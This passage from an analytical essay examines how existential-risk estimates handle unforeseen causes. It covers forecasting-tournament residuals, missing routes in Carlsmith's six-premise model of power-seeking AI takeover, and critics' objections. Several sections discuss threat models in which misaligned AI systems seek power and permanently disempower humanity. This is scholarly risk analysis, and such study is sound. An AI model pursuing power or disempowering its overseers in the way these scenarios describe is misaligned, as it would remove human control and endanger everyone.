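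The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reported median totals of 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for each cause and the experts' median for AI. The experts' medians for the other causes come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The last two rows below are calculated from those medians, assuming the causes are independent.

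| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | left out |
| *Total, asked separately* | 1% | 6% |
| *Named causes combined* | 0.47% | 4.5% |
| *Implied residual* | 0.53% | 1.6% |

Leaving out other natural causes hardly affects the expert column. Even an estimate ten times as high as the superforecasters' would lower the residual by only 0.04 percentage points.

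Superforecasters appear to attribute more than half of all extinction risk to causes not named in the tournament, and experts about a quarter. Ord's two residual categories total 5.3 percent, ten times the superforecasters' residual and more than three times the experts', though he was estimating existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone. The only human-caused risks with their own extinction questions in the tournament were AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, so its residual includes climate change, nanotechnology and accidents in physics experiments as well as dangers nobody has imagined.

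### Why the subtraction is only suggestive

The median estimates for separate causes may not add up to the median total, even when each forecaster's own answers do. Suppose three forecasters each see a 3 percent risk from one cause and none from anything else, and the causes are AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens. The median total is 3 percent, but the median for each cause is zero, because two of the three forecasters put it at zero. Subtracting the cause medians from the median total leaves a residual of 3 percent, although none of the forecasters allowed anything for unnamed dangers. The residual can also be negative. If each forecaster instead put 3 percent on two of the causes and zero on the third, with a different pair each time, the median for every cause would be 3 percent, and these medians would add up to 9 percent against a median total of about 6.

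The institute found that tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. If everyone held the same rank on every question, and each person's total equalled the sum of their estimates for the individual risks, the medians for those risks would add up exactly to the median total. The correlation makes the distortion smaller than in the example, but the published medians don't show how much of it remains.

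The figures in a column also come from different people. The experts' 3 percent for AI is the median estimate of 29 AI specialists, and the pathogen figures are median estimates from only seven biorisk specialists. If specialists worry most about their own subject, these numbers are higher than the whole expert group would have given, and the group's residual is larger than 1.6 percent.

The organisers also handled the pathogen questions differently. They feared that discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so they put these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and asked for no explanations. Williams reports that superforecasters' extinction estimates for both kinds of pathogen fell about tenfold between the two surveys. Using the earlier answers would lower the superforecasters' implied residual from about 0.5 to about 0.4 percent.

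Overlap between causes has the opposite effect. A scenario in which an AI system releases an engineered pathogen could count under both AI and pathogens. Combining the two rows as if they were separate then overstates the total risk from named causes and leaves too little for the residual.

The superforecasters' residual is especially sensitive to what they meant by 1 percent, a natural round number for something very unlikely. A median total of 0.5 percent would have removed nearly the whole gap. Karger said in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and in the institute's own test on the public, the format of the question could change answers enormously.

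Superforecasters' estimates for 2050 give another reason for doubt. They put total extinction risk by that date at 0.3 percent, but the risk from AI at 0.03 percent, from nuclear weapons at 0.01 percent and from other natural causes at 0.0014 percent. There were no pathogen questions for 2050, but the estimates for 2100 come to only about 0.012 percent. That leaves a residual of roughly 0.25 percent by 2050, eight times the figure for AI. Nearly half of the residual for the whole period to 2100 would then fall before 2050, compared with less than a tenth of the AI risk. If the residual mainly represented technologies not yet invented, one would expect more of it to fall late in the century. Superforecasters could have been thinking of overlooked present-day dangers, but it seems more likely that they estimated the total roughly and the parts more carefully.

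The gap is also less striking for disasters short of extinction. Superforecasters gave a 9.05 percent chance that some event would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their named causes combine to 7.8 percent, which leaves a residual of 1.4 percent, or about 15 percent of the total. Killing everyone may take something stranger than the familiar threats, in which case unnamed causes deserve a larger share of extinction risk. But rounding and guesswork also matter more when probabilities are very small, and either explanation would fit these numbers.

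### What respondents had in mind

The written arguments contain little sign that forecasters deliberately set aside probability for unnamed causes. In Hadshar and Williams's account of what participants said about AI and pathogens, unfamiliar technology comes up as part of the AI risk. One team noted that an advanced AI might develop "technologies not currently contemplated" and use them to kill people who would survive known weapons. An assessor who treats the AI row as a named risk and the gap as the unforeseen part would misclassify that danger.

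Williams raises a similar possibility for pathogens. Experts gave much higher extinction estimates than superforecasters, yet the groups broadly agreed about how often laboratory leaks and biological attacks would happen. Experts may have been thinking of routes that the tournament's questions missed, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Or one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. If people can fail to connect the two within a single subject, they can easily fail to do so when estimating the total risk from all causes.

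After four months of discussion, neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other group's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. That result gives no reason to prefer a residual of 0.5 percent to one of 1.6 percent, and success on those questions, which concerned matters such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks, would be weak evidence about extinction in any case.

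A better test would be to subtract the risk each person assigned to named causes from that person's own total before taking a median, which would remove the problem in the three-forecaster example. A more direct method would be to ask forecasters to divide their total among a list of causes that includes "some other cause", then ask how much of that share belongs to dangers nobody has yet described. This would separate climate change and nanotechnology from unforeseen dangers, and each respondent would have to decide whether the remainder was a real allowance or a result of rounding.

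## Routes left out of stepwise models of AI catastrophe

The tournament treated AI as a single cause, but AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways. An estimate for AI can therefore have its own residual, made up of the routes its author did not model. Of such estimates, critics have most closely examined the one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and Carlsmith calls its result a lower bound.

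### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He calls a system *misaligned* if problems with its objectives lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

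He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if earlier premises hold | All premises so far hold | This premise is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
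| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent, but the note gives only the new total. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain and keeps his other four figures gets 9.9 percent.

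He asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

Carlsmith gives examples of AI takeovers that would not meet all six premises. An organisation might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or researchers might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. A system that lacked one of the three APS properties could still seek power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, though he calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

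Other catastrophes would not centre on AI systems seeking power. AI might put the wrong people in power, or misaligned systems might do irreparable harm without trying to gain control. Carlsmith mentions these possibilities but gives no estimate for them. The small allowance in his report covers only unusual kinds of AI takeover.

### How much the missing routes could add

A product of steps estimates only the route that those steps describe, and it puts no upper limit on the total risk from AI. Suppose the modelled route has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and all other AI routes together have a 3 percent chance. If they are independent, the total is

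1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 7.85%

The total would be 8 percent if the modelled route and the other routes could never both lead to catastrophe, and 5 percent if the other routes did so only in cases where the modelled one did too.

Carlsmith's premises offer a way to think about where that 3 percent might come from. At least one of them fails in 94.9 percent of cases, and the product counts no catastrophes in any of those cases. The full probability is

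P(catastrophe) = P(all six hold) + Σ P(premise *k* fails first) × P(catastrophe | premise *k* fails first)

If AI had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when a premise failed, the total risk would nearly double. Carlsmith adds one or two percentage points for those cases, which implies a 1 or 2 percent chance of catastrophe when a premise fails, and his addition covers only systems that seek power.

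Carlsmith's third premise is the first to fail in 31.2 percent of cases, and in those cases aligned systems are reasonably easy to build. AI then mostly does what its operators want, which makes an AI takeover less likely but gives a dictator or a terrorist a more dependable tool. Misuse could therefore be most likely in the cases where the catastrophe Carlsmith models does not occur. If so, the two risks overlap less than they would if they were independent, and the total risk is closer to their sum.

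### The routes that critics name

Misuse is the most obvious omission. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* covers catastrophes caused by human decisions rather than by AI systems acting on their own. Its near-term focus is biological weapons and cyberattacks, which could do great damage and which AI could make accessible to more people.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Carlsmith's model covers part of the accumulative case, because in it humanity could lose power gradually to many competing AI systems. It doesn't cover a collapse that leaves neither humans nor AI in control.

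Another possibility is that developments in AI start or worsen a war between states in which people deliberately use nuclear or other weapons. The research group AI Impacts also lists cataclysmic accidents and destructive competition, in which AI labour intensifies rivalries that leave every party worse off.

Leaving out a route can distort policy as well as the estimate of total risk. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure that helps in one scenario may do harm in another. Limiting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies could keep them away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power. Someone who modelled only one of these dangers would overrate the remedy for it, even if their probability for that danger were correct.

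### A survey with an "other" option

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They published a summary the following year. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". These were the mean answers:

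| Scenario | Mean share |
|---|---|
| A single AI system quickly takes over the world | 16% |
| Many AI systems learn to seek influence, and humans lose control to them | 16% |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans gradually lose influence | 18% |
| War or deliberate misuse (two scenarios combined) | 26% |
| Other scenarios | 25% |

"Other scenarios" also had the highest median, 20 percent, compared with 10 to 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios.

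Carlsmith meant his analysis to cover takeovers in general, including gradual ones and ones involving many systems. If his 5 percent corresponds to the first three rows, which make up about half of the total, then the risk from AI by all routes is about 10 percent. War and misuse together would contribute about 2.5 points, and "other scenarios" another 2.5. This calculation is crude because respondents who thought AI more dangerous may have divided the risk differently from those who were less worried.

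Some respondents described what they had in mind for the "other" share, and at least a few of their scenarios were variations on the takeovers already listed. Most of the rest had no published description at the time, but respondents had clearly foreseen them. The Center on Long-Term Risk later wrote up versions of the scenarios from the survey. Work like this can move a risk from unlisted to listed without changing anyone's estimate of the total risk.

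The averages also combine widely differing estimates. Every option, including "other", had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

### What Carlsmith's reviewers did with the remainder

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess a draft of Carlsmith's report, and twelve allowed it to publish their estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002 percent, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest, more than 77 percent. The median was a little under 3 percent, slightly lower than Carlsmith's own estimate in 2021.

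Most of the disagreement was about Carlsmith's premises. Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 40 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner put the fifth at 20 percent, half of Carlsmith's figure, because he thought people would probably correct misbehaving systems in time.

Nine reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises as well as an overall estimate. For eight of them, the overall estimate is within a percentage point of the product of the six probabilities. These eight added almost nothing for AI takeovers that don't fit the premises, even though Carlsmith had suggested adding a percentage point or two. The format probably encouraged this, because reviewers who had just given six probabilities could multiply them to get an overall estimate.

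One of the eight, Eli Lifland, objected that the premises miss some scenarios, such as the deployment of systems that don't look attractive to use. His overall estimate of 30 percent nevertheless matches the product of his probabilities for the premises. He separately put the chance of existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at 35 to 40 percent. This implies a 7 to 14 percent chance of catastrophe from AI routes outside Carlsmith's model, if they are independent of the routes in it.

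The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose six figures multiply to 44 percent but whose overall estimate was 65 percent. Missing routes explain at most part of the gap, because he also worried that multiplying many steps gives answers that are too low, and he argued for giving some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself.

### Errors inside the modelled route

Soares developed the worry about multiplication in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half. Multiplying *n* such probabilities gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six, regardless of the subject. Soares tested himself on two versions of Carlsmith's argument, and his answers multiplied to 77 percent for the version with three premises and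 69 percent for the one with six.

titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* recounts a well-known example from American politics. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver argued that Donald Trump had to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. Silver had probably treated the stages as too independent, since whatever carried a candidate through the early stages was likely to help in the later ones too.

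To see how large this error can be, suppose that an outcome requires three steps, and that there is an even chance that conditions are dangerous or safe. In dangerous conditions each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, and in safe conditions it has a 10 percent chance. Each step on its own has a probability of 50 percent, so careless multiplication gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is

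(0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 36.5%

An assessor could reach the same figure by multiplying conditional probabilities. Once the first step happens, dangerous conditions look more likely, so the assessor should give the second step 82 percent and the third 89 percent. Carlsmith warned that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true and to adjust the later probabilities far enough.

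Adding a residual doesn't correct this error, because the missing probability belongs to the modelled route. Someone who noticed the total was too low and raised "other" to compensate might get a better total, but would be wrong about where the danger lay.

### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

Soares's further objection does concern missing routes. Carlsmith's model is *conjunctive*, since catastrophe requires every premise to hold. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of many routes is enough for catastrophe. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He believes most possible outcomes are ruinous and that humanity can avoid them only by following a narrow course.

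On this view, survival is the outcome that depends on several premises all being true. In his review, Soares gave an example in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that handles it competently. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5 percent. Soares used these numbers, which he didn't endorse, to show that someone trying to sound moderate would get a very different answer by listing the requirements for survival.

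Carlsmith answered that this argument depends on whether humanity needs all three. Humanity might survive with less time, or with a less competent research community if the problem is easy. Leaving out routes to survival makes the estimate of catastrophe too high, the opposite of the error caused by leaving out routes to catastrophe.

He also held that some arguments really are conjunctive, and gave the example of someone winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning during a shark attack. He thought nearly every account of AI takeover involves enormous damage, strong incentives to build the systems and a hard alignment problem, so he doubted that cases outside his premises accounted for close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Soares's main candidates for such cases were accidental deployment and a general category of strange and surprising exceptions.

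Carlsmith's reply seems fairly persuasive for takeovers, since it is hard to describe a takeover in which most of his premises are false. The reply doesn't apply to misuse or war, which can happen without a misaligned system.

Unforeseen *methods* of takeover are also distinct from unforeseen routes. When Carlsmith and Soares discussed how an AI system might gain a decisive advantage, Carlsmith wrote that "things we can't think of right now" was plausibly the biggest category. His fifth premise already covers those methods, because it is about whether AI systems will succeed in disempowering humanity by any means. Including them in a residual for missing routes would therefore count them twice.

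### Uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

In 2022, Froolow, a health economist, looked for existing models that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each step a probability. He found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews that used the same steps with different probabilities. He then asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps without the 2070 deadline.

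Averaged in the usual way, their answers gave a risk between 10 and 50 percent. Froolow instead used the spread of answers to represent uncertainty about the true probability of each step, and calculated how the final risk would vary. More than half of the resulting distribution was below 3 percent, and his best estimate was 1.6 percent.

The three-step example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each step has a true probability of either 10 or 90 percent, with even odds, independently of the others. The average risk is 12.5 percent, but in seven of the eight combinations the risk is about 8 percent or less, because a single low value is enough to make the product small. If the steps instead share a common cause, as they did before, there is an even chance that the risk is 73 percent. The claim that humanity probably faces a low risk therefore depends heavily on how closely the steps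 are connected. The average is also the figure that belongs in a total, as with Ord's figure for unforeseen risks.

Froolow distinguished *parameter uncertainty* (doubt about the numbers in a model) from *structural uncertainty* (doubt about the model's form). The result below 3 percent comes from an analysis of parameter uncertainty. He warned that it holds only under specific assumptions about structure and covers only an out-of-control AI. He planned a companion analysis of structural uncertainty, which he expected to reach more conventional conclusions, and he thought that anything deeper would need an expert in AI risk. Missing routes are a structural problem, because varying Carlsmith's six probabilities, however widely, cannot add misuse to the model.

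Erik Jenner pointed out in a reply to Froolow that the survey was likely to worsen a conjunctive model's bias. Some respondents will answer near 50 percent because anything else feels overconfident, and others will fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Jenner guessed that the same survey, applied to a disjunctive model, would produce a far higher estimate, and said it would be "just as bad".

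He suggested taking a weighted average of the results from several models, although he wasn't enthusiastic about this either. Equal weights on Carlsmith's original 5 percent and the 77.5 percent from Soares's example would give about 41 percent. Adding a point or two for missing routes would matter little by comparison, and could not correct for choosing the wrong model structure.

### A model that starts from survival

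A more recent approach lists the ways humanity could survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, begins with a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. In two of its four survival stories, AI never becomes extremely powerful. In the third, AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity, and in the fourth, people can reliably detect and disable systems that would.

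Destruction requires all four stories to fail. If, for illustration, each had a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 6.25 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on a list of ways that AI could kill people, so it includes methods and routes that nobody has thought of.

The model has the same weakness Carlsmith found in Soares's example. It overstates the risk if there is a fifth way to survive. It also covers only destruction, not permanent dystopia. An aligned AI system that helped a dictator stay in power forever would count as a success in the third story, so an assessor using Ord's definition would have to add that outcome separately.

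### Whether to add an "other" term

Defenders of a partial model can argue that it is useful as long as it is labeled accurately. Carlsmith's title and abstract specify power-seeking AI, and his reviewers had specific premises to dispute. A term for "other" routes has no steps to examine, so an assessor could set it at 1 percent or 20 percent without contradicting any particular argument, and could choose the value to reach whatever total seemed right beforehand.

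A wish to appear modest could also inflate the "other" term, the probability given to unnamed routes to AI catastrophe. titotal imagines a man who knows little about supervolcanoes and is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. He feels it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that there won't be one, so he says 5 percent, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Someone estimating the "other" term could easily do the same, because a very small number seems overconfident when the routes are unknown.

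However, an accurate label may not be enough. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* noted that a narrow definition lowers an estimate by moving some of the risk into another category, which may give a false sense of security, and suggested discussing a more general estimate alongside the narrow one. One such estimate comes from a large survey by AI Impacts, in which the median machine learning researcher appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 percent. This estimate doesn't depend on any particular route to catastrophe, but it has the usual weaknesses of asking people for a total probability.

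Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing AI takeover can use Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate without an "other" term. But using it alone for the AI row of a table like Ord's would assume that misuse, war and gradual collapse add no risk.

Splitting the extra term by which premise fails makes it harder to inflate. To add 20 percentage points to Carlsmith's original estimate, an assessor would have to believe that AI has a 21 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if at least one of his premises fails. In more than a third of those cases, nobody can build an APS system by 2070, so the assessor would need to explain how weaker AI could do so much harm, or defend a probability above 21 percent for the remaining cases.

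## The case against putting a number on unforeseen risk

An assessor who adds a term for missing AI routes can at least ask which of Carlsmith's premises would have to fail. Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks can't be checked this way, and some critics think it shouldn't have a number at all. In 2020, a reviewer for the Washington Legal Foundation, an American free-market advocacy group, wrote that the odds of a totally unforeseen catastrophe are "by definition unknowable". The reviewer also dismissed Ord's 1 in 6 total, which includes those odds, with the scientists' put-down "not even wrong".

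That dismissal combines several objections that need separate answers. The number might be arbitrary or untestable, the reasoning behind it might lead to absurd conclusions, or errors in the surrounding estimates might affect it.

### Why 1 in 30 and not 1 in 3,000

Ord's main evidence against a much lower estimate of unforeseen risk, such as 1 in 3,000, is that people a century ago would have missed most of today's largest dangers. This is evidence about the share of risk that goes unforeseen, and converting that share into a probability requires an estimate of the other risks. The other risks in Ord's table combine to 15 percent, and his figure for unforeseen risks is about 22 percent of that. Someone who agreed with him about the history and kept the same ratio, but put the other risks at 0.15 percent, would arrive at 1 in 3,000, a hundredth of his figure.

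Guesses about everyday quantities have natural limits on how wrong they can be. As titotal points out, someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows that the answer is well below 20 billion and well above the population of Vatican City, which leaves a range of about five orders of magnitude. The probability of human extinction has no such limits, so a guess can be wrong by almost any amount.

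Data may not help much either. Unforeseen risks have no trend to extrapolate, and even a known trend can give an unreliable estimate. Researchers who catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years found that the death tolls followed a power law, a pattern in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate. titotal extended the trend to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take this very seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the line would make the answer at least 1,000 times smaller.

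An assessor also cannot defer to specialists, because nobody can specialise in a danger that nobody has described. Ord had to use his own judgement. Judgement tends to improve when people soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day, but no one gets that kind of feedback about existential risk.

Someone can be very unsure of a probability and still know that it is tiny. For example, titotal couldn't say how likely Vladimir Putin is to slip on a banana peel and die next year, but he is confident that it won't happen. A moderate number can nevertheless feel like the modest choice in these conditions. Titotal's imaginary acquaintance gave Yellowstone a 5 percent chance of a huge eruption out of modesty, and 1 in 30 is suspiciously close to that.

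David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, argues that strong claims about the long-term future should by default get a trivial probability. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he criticises people who assign such claims a probability like 1 percent without offering much new evidence. He gives the example of a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, which he would put below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Anyone can invent countless incompatible futures like this one, he argues, and since their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent, most of them must be extremely unlikely.

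His argument works well against any particular scenario, but a residual row covers many scenarios at once. A thousand independent dangers with a 1 in 30,000 chance each would combine to about 1 in 30, which is Ord's figure. With a 1 in 3 million chance each, they would combine to about 1 in 3,000. Each danger looks negligible in both cases, so a rule of treating unsupported scenarios as negligible doesn't help us choose between the two totals.

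Ord answers the charge of arbitrariness the same way he defended publishing any estimates, by arguing that it would be almost irresponsible to describe the dangers only in words. Leaving out the number would hide the arbitrary judgement without removing it.

In a comment on Thorstad's post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people Thorstad was criticising, likewise equated refusing to give a number with choosing zero. He also objected to treating one side's starting assumptions as the default. Thorstad finds it implausible that humanity will soon make itself permanently safe, and Chappell finds Thorstad's confidence that this won't happen just as implausible, so neither can win by demanding that the other supply all the arguments.

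These replies justify giving some number, but not just one. Someone who gives equal weight to 1 in 30 and 1 in 3,000 should use the average, about 1 in 60. If they give 1 in 30 only a one in ten chance, the average falls to about 1 in 275. An assessor who published both the range and the weights would let readers see which judgement most affected the result. Ord's margin of error, a factor of 3 either way, seems far too narrow for a figure with so little support.

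### What could show that the figure is too high

Surviving a century without an unforeseen catastrophe would be only weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the true risk is 1 in 30, humanity has about a 97 percent chance of getting through the century without such a catastrophe. If it is 1 in 3,000, the chance is 99.97 percent. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely at the start would, after a safe century, give the lower one a probability of about 51 percent. At a constant risk, it would take nearly 70 safe centuries to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

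Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that a quicker test would be to plot when people recognised each danger and see whether such discoveries are becoming less frequent. He didn't think there were particular signs that they were.

Astronomers use the falling rate of new detections to estimate that there are about 920 near-Earth asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across and that they have found about 95 percent of them. This works because the number of asteroids hardly changes and astronomers keep searching. Neither condition holds for dangers in general, since new technology creates more of them and a quiet decade might only mean that fewer people were searching. A fall in the discovery rate for dangers would be a reason to expect fewer overlooked ones in the world as it is, but it would be much weaker evidence about technologies that nobody has invented. Tracking that rate is still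 the most promising test available, and a clear fall despite a growing search effort ought to lower Ord's figure.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we also can't estimate the risk of extinction by trusting people who have done well on questions with known answers. They were writing about AI forecasts, but their reasoning extends to unforeseen risks.

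Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The forecaster can point to similar past events, as car insurers do, or calculate the answer from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts. A forecaster who can do neither has to rely on personal judgement and ask others to trust it because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable events and no adequate theory for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters of that risk can only use the third way.

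Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters to show how little a track record reveals about rare events. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so hugely exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. The events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score better. Under the Brier score, which penalises the square of the error, it would take about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic exaggeration of small risks.

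That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because the two people forecast different events, and only about 1 percent of those events are unlikely enough for the difference between them to matter. A test using only rare events would be much faster. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance and none of them happens, either that person is exaggerating the risk or has had bad luck that occurs about 5 percent of the time. If the events were each given a 1 in 30 chance, 100 of them would be enough.

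Researchers could adapt this to the residual category. Each January, forecasters could list the likely causes of the year's worst disasters and estimate the chance that the worst one will have a cause not on the list. If they kept overestimating that chance, their record would be some reason to distrust a high figure for unforeseen existential risk.

It would be only a modest reason, however, because Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, and that objection is much harder to answer. They describe someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, which nobody would believe. A good record on floods and bank failures might be almost as irrelevant to predicting an unprecedented catastrophe.

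The reviewer for the Washington Legal Foundation admits that falsifiability is too strict a standard, since it would rule out much of psychology and economics, and no one alive will be able to check the prediction that the Sun will engulf the Earth in billions of years. The reviewer proposes asking whether experts have the facts needed to make a claim with any confidence. Ord plainly doesn't have them for his estimate of 1 in 30, but evidence could still count against his reasons for it. If historians found that scientists in 1930 had described most of today's main dangers, or if AI and engineered pandemics turned out to be much less dangerous than he thinks, that would weaken his argument for a large unforeseen share, and he ought to lower the number.

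Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was following the usual Bayesian method of starting with a prior probability and revising it as evidence comes in. He accepted that with so little evidence, people who start in different places "don't necessarily all get moved to the same end point". This is a reasonable way to form a personal opinion, but because people can end up with different estimates, someone else might refuse to be guided by his.

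Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy. They don't mind researchers making such forecasts or companies using them, and they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation, and that a controversial guess can't serve as one. They want governments to choose measures that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader commented under the essay that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that the measures should be good ones in that case too.

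This limit also seems about right for unforeseen risks. An allowance for them mostly supports broad precautions, such as better institutions, rather than bans, because nobody knows what to ban. Some critics would skip the probabilities and spend the money on resilience. A city council or a foundation can reasonably act on a rough number when the cost is small and falls on people who have agreed to pay it, but an estimate of 1 in 30 would be a poor justification for stopping a line of research.

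### Whether ignorance is a reason for alarm

When Koehler and Wiblin interviewed Ord, Koehler asked whether it was a coincidence that the less precedent a risk in his table has, the higher its probability tends to be. For example, asteroids, which have a long record, have a tiny probability, while AI has no record and the largest probability. Ord said the connection was strong, because a long record provides data showing that the rate is low.

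That answer made her worry about an "explosion of concern", because if uncertainty is a reason for alarm, the unknown should alarm people most. Wiblin agreed that the principle seemed to prove too much, since it implies that everyone should work on the subject they know least about.

Suppose ignorance alone justified a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe. People are ignorant of future dangers from chemistry, physics and biology, so each field would get its own 1 in 30 chance, for a combined risk of nearly 10 percent. Dividing science into ten fields would raise the total to 29 percent, even though nothing about the world had changed.

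Ord conceded that "one could make some kind of proving too much case" and said it would be interesting to explore. He connected it with an old, unsolved puzzle in the philosophy of science. Scientists could write down endlessly many hypotheses, yet they somehow reject nearly all of them before testing any. Ord suspected that something similar happens when people decide which possible dangers to take seriously.

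Koehler offered Ord a different defence. Unknown dangers may be the most worrying, but people can't do anything about them, so it makes sense to work on something else. This might justify Ord's priorities, but his table would still need to put unforeseen risks at the top.

A better reply is that ignorance widens the range of possible values, but an assessor needs evidence to decide where to centre it. Ord's evidence is historical, and he gives unforeseen risks a third of the probability he gives AI, so he isn't following the principle Koehler attacked. Her objection defeats a defence of 1 in 30 that rests on "we just don't know". It doesn't affect the argument from past surprises, which still has the weakness that it yields only a share, not an absolute probability.

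Unforeseen developments can also be good. Future science may well provide protections that nobody has imagined, just as it may provide weapons. Thorstad warns of a "naming game" in which people endlessly invent scenarios that would make the future terrible or wonderful. Ord's table has no row for unforeseen protections, so they could appear there only as lower figures for the other risks. His figures presumably reflect some of this effect, since he expects humanity to respond to the dangers it sees. An assessor who considers unknown dangers but ignores unknown defences will overestimate the total risk.

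### Whether ranking risks exaggerates them

The last objection is that when someone estimates many risks, the largest estimate is usually too high. Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose threat A has a 0.25 percent chance of destroying humanity and threat B has a 1 percent chance. An assessor gets B nearly right, at 1.1 percent, but overestimates A eightfold, at 2 percent. A then ranks above B only because of the error.

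In June 2026, titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* reported a simulation of how large the effect might be. It needs assumptions about the true risks, the errors and the number of threats:

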